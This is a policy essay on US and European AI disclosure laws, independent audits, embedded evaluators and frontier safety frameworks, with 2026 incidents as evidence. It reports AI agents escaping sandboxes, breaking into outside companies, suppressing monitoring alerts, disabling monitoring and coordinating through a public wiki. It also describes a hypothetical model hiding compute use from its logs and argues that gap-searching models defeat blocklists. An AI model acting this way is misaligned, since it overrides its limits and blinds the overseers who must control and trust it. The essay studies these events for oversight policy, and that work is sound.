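An auditor's findings are of little use if the company can influence them. In December 2025, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute complained that the companies' external reviewers were not truly independent. According to Euronews (2025), one reason was that Google DeepMind used outside evaluators that it paid. A spokesperson replied that the company takes a "rigorous, science-led approach to AI safety", which does not address the payments. For the summer index, the institute asked companies to disclose their financial, governance and commercial ties to each evaluator.

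Being paid by a company does not necessarily disqualify an evaluator, since companies pay their financial auditors too. It matters more whether the company can drop an evaluator over an unwelcome finding, and whether the public would then learn of the finding. So far, companies have given the least access to the groups most independent of them.

| Check | Independence | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
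| Future of Life Institute's index | The institute chose the reviewers | Public documents and survey answers | Grades and evidence, but not individual reviewers' grades |
| METR's review of Anthropic's August risk report | Outside organisation, but Anthropic could veto publication | The company's internal version of the report | Published without redactions |
| METR and Redwood Research's Hugging Face inquiry | Outside organisations, which agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards or response | Agents' activity over 18 days | Findings published |
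| Two-tier proposal by Carlucci and colleagues | A designated auditor | Full operating data | Combined or redacted indicators |

### The checks still to come

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 provides for an external auditor, internal controls and a board committee, Associated Press reported. President Trump signed it with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable. An outsider might be able to confirm that a signatory had hired an auditor, but would have no right under the accord to see the audit or insist on a thorough one. If a company falsely told customers that it was complying, a state could still try to sue it for deception, as California has sued OpenAI over its safety assurances.

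Illinois goes further with SB 315, which requires annual audits from 2028. An auditor who can inspect records could check things that a reader of a framework cannot, such as whether a promised monitor was running in a given month. For example, Anthropic's filters for biological weapons had been off for many of its contractors' conversations, and a competent audit might have found that before the company did.

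What an auditor can find also depends on the standard the auditor applies. The audits that California's legislators removed from SB 53 would have tested whether developers followed their own protocols, so a company that had promised very little could have passed easily. The FRONTIER Act in Congress would combine independent audits with federal minimum requirements for frameworks, so an auditor could find that a company had kept its promises but failed to meet the federal requirements.

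Annual audits are also slow compared with how quickly the industry changes. If a company revised its statutory framework as often as Anthropic has revised its voluntary policy, an auditor would have to work out which promises applied on which days. The audit might finish after the company had retired the models it covered.

Two California bills concern the people who check AI developers' work. As first proposed in 2025, AB 1405 would have AI auditors register with the state and let the public report their misconduct. The public could then check whether an auditor was registered, but not whether a particular audit was good. SB 813, in its original form, would have the state designate private bodies to certify AI systems. A certificate would show that someone other than the developer had applied a standard. It would be most useful if the certifier published that standard and the reasons for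 its decision, and least useful if developers could choose the most lenient certifier.

Embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company, could see the most. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed them in his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* and committed Anthropic to having them without waiting for competitors. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment. Companies would be inviting these evaluators voluntarily, unlike nuclear plants, which must admit inspectors by law.

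An evaluator who is present every day can notice what a company forgot to examine. One working inside Anthropic, for example, could have asked whether anyone had searched the transcripts of its cybersecurity tests for break-ins. METR's researcher found ways past the monitors within weeks of working there.

Working inside a company also creates pressures that the Future of Life Institute's reviewers do not face. An embedded evaluator depends on the company for access, gets to know the staff, and may want to be invited back. To be more useful than a well-informed employee, the evaluator would need to be able to choose what to examine, read the raw logs without asking the team under review, and report a serious problem to a regulator without the company's permission. The right to publish is harder to arrange because the company has legitimate secrets to protect. One workable rule would let the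 company redact technical details but not the evaluator's conclusion, so the public would at least learn whether the evaluator thought the safeguards were adequate.

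## Are these disclosures worth having?

California adopted disclosure rules after a stricter bill was vetoed. In 2024 Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco proposed SB 1047, which would have required the largest developers to undergo outside safety audits and keep a way to shut their models down, and would have made their legal liability for harm clearer, according to CalMatters. Elon Musk and prominent AI researchers supported the bill, while Meta and OpenAI opposed it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs AI transparency bill prioritizing safety* (2025). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and convened a group of experts, whose report became the basis of SB 53.

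In his veto message, which KQED quotes, Newsom warned that SB 1047 could give the public "a false sense of security about controlling this fast-moving technology". He was objecting to the bill's focus on the largest and most expensive models, not to safety documents in general. The objection would also apply to SB 53, which covers only models above a high computing threshold. The evidence for it from 2026 is mixed. The University of Toronto's experimental computer worm ran on publicly available models that no frontier developer would have had to report on, but the models that entered other organisations' systems came from four large developers. By September Newsom was asking state agencies how to require audits and a shutdown mechanism, both of which SB 1047 had included.

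### Evidence for the next law

The main argument for disclosure is that legislators don't yet know enough to write good rules. Singer and colleagues describe a dilemma: early laws may entrench policies that don't work, while waiting may leave the public exposed. They see SB 53 as a way out because it makes companies produce evidence that legislators can use in later laws. The idea comes from the governor's expert report. In a July 2025 press release, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, Senator Scott Wiener credits that report with his bill's "trust, but verify" approach. Tino Cuéllar, who has since joined Anthropic, co-led the report and helped write the study by Singer and colleagues, so the report and the study are not independent endorsements.

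Policy did move quickly in 2026. The experts who advised Newsom that autumn recommended that the state set baseline safety standards, require independent testing throughout training and deployment, and gain the power to cap the use of AI to design its successors (Random Length News, *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards*, 2026). But Newsom had convened them because of cyberattacks by AI agents, which the public had not learned about through SB 53.

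It is hard to judge from outside what the law itself has contributed. Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) reports that Wiener said in February it was too soon to assess the law, which had been in force for a month. By December, developers on the default schedule should have sent the state at least three rounds of summaries on internal use, but only officials can say whether they learned anything from the summaries.

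Supporters also argue that written commitments give staff and prosecutors something to hold a company to. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said SB 53 would "create real accountability", according to The San Francisco Standard's *Newsom signs AI safety law opposed by Meta, Google, OpenAI* (2025). Whether staff can hold a company to its commitments depends on who can safely speak up. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed who is eligible for protection and weakened safeguards that critics had sought. The act protects employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on another team who notices a disabled monitor may not qualify. CalMatters reports that Newsom's advisers recommended extending the protection to contractors and former employees.

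Prosecutors have used the act less than its supporters might have expected, since California's suit against OpenAI cites older laws on its title page. The written commitments were still useful. The Midas Project could accuse OpenAI of breaking one over GPT-5.3-Codex only because OpenAI had published it and outsiders could compare it with the system card.

The California Legislature also expected disclosure to promote competition, which requires outsiders to compare companies, as the Future of Life Institute and Guidelight have done. But none of the year's evidence shows that customers or investors act on such comparisons.

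### Companies that set their own standard

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, calls SB 53 a good first step that would be "woefully inadequate" as a federal law. It identifies four gaps: nobody systematically verifies that companies keep their commitments, the commitments need not be adequate, no agency can update the rules as the technology changes, and nobody has emergency powers. The group points out that SB 53 does not require a company to reduce a substantial catastrophic risk it finds in a model the public is already using.

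The company behind the invented research model could release it and publish a summary admitting that the model takes computing power without permission, hides this from its log and poses a substantial risk. Unless it had promised in its own framework to withdraw such a model, the company could then keep selling it, and even a complete and honest disclosure would not have reduced the danger.

The expert report behind SB 53 supports these critics too. In a passage that Americans for Responsible Innovation quotes, it says that "transparency alone is insufficient", citing tobacco companies, which distorted public understanding even though the evidence against them was available. It concludes that someone independent must check an industry's claims. Newsom himself said the law "does a little, not enough".

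Dean Ball defends the law's open standards, arguing that legislators cannot yet define good ones. He advised on the study by Singer and colleagues and now works at OpenAI. Gallagher agrees that policymakers probably should not write the technical rules, but denies that companies must therefore write their own. She points to a proposal by Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, and Anthropic's Clark. Under it, the government would decide what outcomes it wants, and private bodies it licenses would compete to develop ways of achieving them.

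Hadfield later served on Newsom's panel, which recommended a similar system in which the state would license auditors and could revoke the licence of any auditor that lacked independence or expertise. Rif Saurous of METR told a state Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories so that they keep getting work. The panel therefore suggested that state officials might assign auditors to companies, which would remove much of the auditors' incentive to please the companies.

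Licensed auditors would still need the means to check what companies tell them. Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas School of Law warns of a "tokenocracy", in which only people with enough computing power can do the research needed to hold laboratories accountable (Broadband Breakfast, *A Looming 'Tokenocracy' Threatens Regulators Ability to Govern AI*, 2026). Records from hundreds of agents are also too long for people to read without help. Investigators used AI tools on the agents' records, but Alan Chan of the think tank GovAI described those tools as "super, super unreliable" (Gioino, *'We can't trust them completely'*, 2026).

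The complaint that SB 53 is too weak has held up well. In 2026 the state decided that the best-known escape of the year was not reportable, and the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex depended on the meaning of a promise that the developer had both written and interpreted. This is a reason to keep disclosure and add other measures to it. An auditor needs a written commitment to audit against, and a regulator with emergency powers needs to know when there is an emergency.

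### Do the frameworks promise more than anyone knows?

Adding audits will not necessarily fix disclosures that mislead. In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer argue that companies write as though their tests settled what their models can do. They published the piece in a Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) series whose authors speak only for themselves. MIRI is a research organisation long concerned with the dangers of advanced AI.

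Collman and his co-authors quote the frameworks and add the words they think are missing. Where Google DeepMind described its safeguards for models that "pose risks of severe harm through misuse", they insert "we assess to" before "pose". The safeguards apply only to models the company has found to be dangerous, so a dangerous model that passed the tests would not get them. They make the same kind of correction to Anthropic's and Meta's documents.

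They would have a framework answer four questions:

- How likely is it that the company has failed to anticipate a dangerous capability?
- How likely is it to miss such a capability when a model acquires it?
- How likely is it that no adequate safeguard will be available?
- How much risk remains after every safeguard?

None of the five frameworks that Collman and colleagues reviewed gave probabilities or described a process for estimating them. They contrast this with NASA, which often publishes its estimated chance of catastrophic failure and the level of risk at which it would halt. Petroleum companies separate the risks that management has formally documented from those the institution did not expect, and they investigate near misses partly to move risks from the second group to the first.

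A list of known dangers is especially weak protection against a system that searches for gaps. Suppose there are 100 ways out of a test environment and the company has blocked 99. A model that tries one exit at random will be stopped 99% of the time, but a model that keeps trying exits until one works will almost always get out, unless somebody notices the failed attempts. The company could truthfully report that it had blocked 99% of all routes, known and unknown, but a reader would learn very little from that figure about the risk from the second model.

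Some of the criticism is out of date. Collman and colleagues reviewed the December 2023 version of OpenAI's framework and early 2025 versions of the other four. Since then, Anthropic has begun to rate the total risk remaining after safeguards and to list ways the rating could be wrong, while OpenAI treats a model as having crossed a threshold if the company cannot rule that out. Collman and his co-authors also believe that disaster is the most likely result if anyone builds superintelligence with today's understanding, so they expect honest numbers to look terrible. Readers who doubt this may still want to know how often a company expects its tests to fail.

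Their advice to assume that something important has been missed looks sounder after 2026. Anthropic, for example, found its models' break-ins only months after they happened. Chan also told reporters that companies often run models internally without key safeguards, so the pre-release tests in a system card may be accurate for the product but mislead readers about how the company itself uses the model.

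A misleading framework is worse than none only if it makes readers trust the developer more. It did not reassure the Future of Life Institute's reviewers, whose best grade for existential safety was a D+. Legislators and customers with less time may be easier to reassure. A law could reduce the risk of false reassurance, with little added burden, by requiring companies to state what their tests would miss. The European Code comes close, because signatories must tell the AI Office which foreseeable conditions would undermine their justification for accepting a model's risks.

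### Speculation, burden and distraction

The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry association, opposed SB 53 because it would make developers prepare "for hypothetical risks rather than addressing actual, demonstrable harms". It was reasonable to call escape from human control hypothetical in September 2025, when most of the evidence came from artificial tests, but escapes themselves are no longer hypothetical. Singer and colleagues note that risks that were hypothetical when the law passed are now documented concerns, including models that gain unauthorised access to outside databases.

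No known incident has come near the harm that the law counts as catastrophic. A critic could therefore accept that models escape and still call a catastrophic escape hypothetical. The absence of a catastrophe so far is weak evidence for that view. California's complaint counts more than 80 losses of control at OpenAI during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) cautions that these are cases the company reported, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. If they were 80 independent and similar events, and none led to catastrophe, the chance of catastrophe per event could still be as high as

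3 / 80 ≈ 4%

at the usual 95% confidence. The true figure for mostly mild incidents is surely far lower, but the record is too short to show this. It also says little about more capable models.

Other opponents were more worried about who makes the rules. Collin McCune, head of government affairs at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, found some of SB 53's provisions thoughtful but saw the "biggest danger" as the precedent it set for states to lead instead of Congress. Meta, Alphabet and OpenAI also lobbied against the bill and said they preferred uniform federal rules. New York and Illinois did follow California, but they passed similar laws. OpenAI met all three states' requirements with one document, released on the day the Illinois House passed SB 315, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* (2026).

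The burden has therefore been modest so far and falls on very few companies. It may grow as more models cross the computing threshold. Mondaq's article cites projections that the number of models above it will rise from a handful to about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. California's revenue test would still exempt most small companies from the heavier duties.

Other critics think frontier laws leave out too much. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights organisation, says her group has not focused on self-improving AI because it is concerned with how people experience the technology today. In an interview in Between The Lines' *AI Potential Danger Provokes Calls for Development Slow Down, Regulation*, she traces the harms of both self-improving AI and today's technology to companies making decisions too fast to ask whether they have reduced the risks.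 Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, accept that rules for a few frontier companies "may be necessary today" but call them "wholly incomplete", because Congress never dealt with the surveillance and market concentration that AI companies build on.

California's recent record gives little support to the idea that attention to rogue AI crowds out attention to present harms. Newsom signed dozens of bills in September, some to protect children, workers and people who live near data centres. The Associated Press reports that at least eight states were already suing OpenAI over claims that ChatGPT harms children and gives dangerous medical advice. Some civil liberties advocates are also concerned about internal models. *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* (Toh, 2026), published by the Brennan Center for Justice, argues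 that safeguards must cover risky internal uses of advanced models as well as public releases.

California Attorney General Rob Bonta may have raised the most useful objection for anyone designing a disclosure rule. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that when he sued the company, he dismissed "science fiction fantasies of rogue AI systems run amok" and blamed a culture that puts growth ahead of safety. On his account, the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI chose to test dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight. If he is right, it would have been more useful to know who approved the test, how many staff were watching it and what deadline they were working to than to have a description of the model's inclinations.

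### Does candour get punished?

SB 53's duty to keep promises can make precise ones expensive. Suppose a company promises in its statutory framework that staff will review every monitoring alert within a day. It receives 1,000 alerts a month and keeps the promise 99.9% of the time, so one review a month is late. If a court treated each late review as a separate violation and imposed the maximum penalty, the company would owe

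12 × $1 million = $12 million a year

A competitor that had promised to review alerts "as appropriate" would owe no penalty for the same performance. Anthropic chose to satisfy SB 53 with a thin compliance framework and keep its detailed commitments in a voluntary policy. That choice is consistent with this explanation but does not prove the motive.

The penalty is unlikely to be the main deterrent. Gallagher gives OpenAI's valuation earlier in 2026 as $730 billion, and $12 million is less than 0.002% of that. Lawsuits under other laws are a bigger threat, because a court could order a company to change how it works and give up profits. The company's own publications can become evidence in those cases.

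OpenAI's disclosures have been used against it. In October it reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. It later published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they grow more capable. Bonta cited both in his complaint, according to the Associated Press. State attorneys general had already drawn on an OpenAI disclosure by August. *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026) demands records about cases in which models used "publicly exposed credentials" on other services, wording apparently taken from OpenAI's own account. By admitting what had happened, OpenAI told investigators which documents to ask for. Google, which confirmed its model's break-ins only after a newspaper asked, had apparently faced no comparable suit by early December.

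However, Bonta accuses OpenAI of giving the public false assurances, not of saying too much. He also alleges that it answered his subpoenas partly with what the complaint calls "self-serving blog posts", as The Vanguard USA reports. A company that had described its weaknesses accurately from the start would be harder to accuse of deception. Anthropic published a long account of its risks and disclosed its own break-ins, and California had apparently not sued it either, though its incidents were smaller and Bonta was examining it.

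The two companies that disclosed most have not stopped disclosing. OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk* on 18 November, two days after California sued. Legal pressure could still lead companies to leave things out of their next frameworks, and outsiders would have trouble noticing. Legislators could reduce this problem by offering some protection to a company that promptly admits a failure, as GovAI has proposed, and none to a company that gives a false reassurance.

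Publishing a list of sandbox exceptions could help attackers, but naming the official who can stop a model carries much less of that risk. Secrecy about the sandbox also did not protect OpenAI in July. KQED reports that the agents got out through a previously unknown flaw in the one internal service they could reach, so they did not need a published description of the sandbox.

### What would the public have learned without the laws?

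One way to measure the value of disclosure laws is to look at how each of the most important facts about loss of control from 2026 became public.

| Fact | How the public learned it | Did a disclosure law require publication? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face announced the attack, and OpenAI later admitted its part | No |
| About 700 agents joined the attack | METR and Redwood Research published an inquiry that OpenAI had allowed | No |
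| Anthropic's models broke into four organisations | Anthropic announced it | No |
| Google's model broke into three companies | *The Wall Street Journal* asked Google | No |
| OpenAI's agents used a German wiki as a noticeboard | Outside researchers found the edits | No |
| OpenAI's agents interacted unexpectedly with US government websites | OpenAI announced it after a review | No |
| OpenAI lost control of agents more than 80 times in testing | The attorney general sued | No; OpenAI told his office, and the complaint made it public |
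| Anthropic uses an unreleased model that is more capable than Mythos 5 | Anthropic's risk report | No |
| GPT-5.6 Sol exceeds users' intentions more often than GPT-5.5 | OpenAI's system card | Possibly, but OpenAI published such cards before the law |
| OpenAI's three tiers for loss of control | OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* | Largely; SB 53 requires a framework, but not these tiers |

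The laws appear to have produced statements of policy, while the facts about what models had done came from companies, victims, researchers, journalists and a prosecutor. The policies are still a gain. OpenAI, for example, set out tiers for loss of control only in a document written for regulators. The European Code, which requires every signatory to analyse loss of control, is probably part of the reason.

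The table leaves out whatever companies told officials in confidence. California's internal-use summaries and the incident reports that OpenAI and Anthropic filed in Europe might contain important facts. These channels do not seem to have worked well, since Commissioner Henna Virkkunen said that her officials had learned of some cases from the press. Laws may also encourage disclosure that they do not require. A company that expects a subpoena has a reason to publish its own account first, so companies might not have made some of the announcements in the table if there were no regulators.

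When disclosure is voluntary, outsiders cannot tell whether a silent company has nothing to report or is withholding something. In July KQED noted that only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed containment failures, and warned that the silence of Google DeepMind, Meta and others did not mean they had none. Google's model had in fact broken into three companies in May, and Meta's had also entered outside systems.

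Much of what the public did learn also followed from one event. Hugging Face announced the attack before OpenAI had traced it to its own test, and Anthropic searched its old transcripts only after that. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* notes that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts days after OpenAI did. If Hugging Face had missed the intrusion or dealt with it quietly, OpenAI and Anthropic might not have looked, and no American law would have required them to publish anything they did find.
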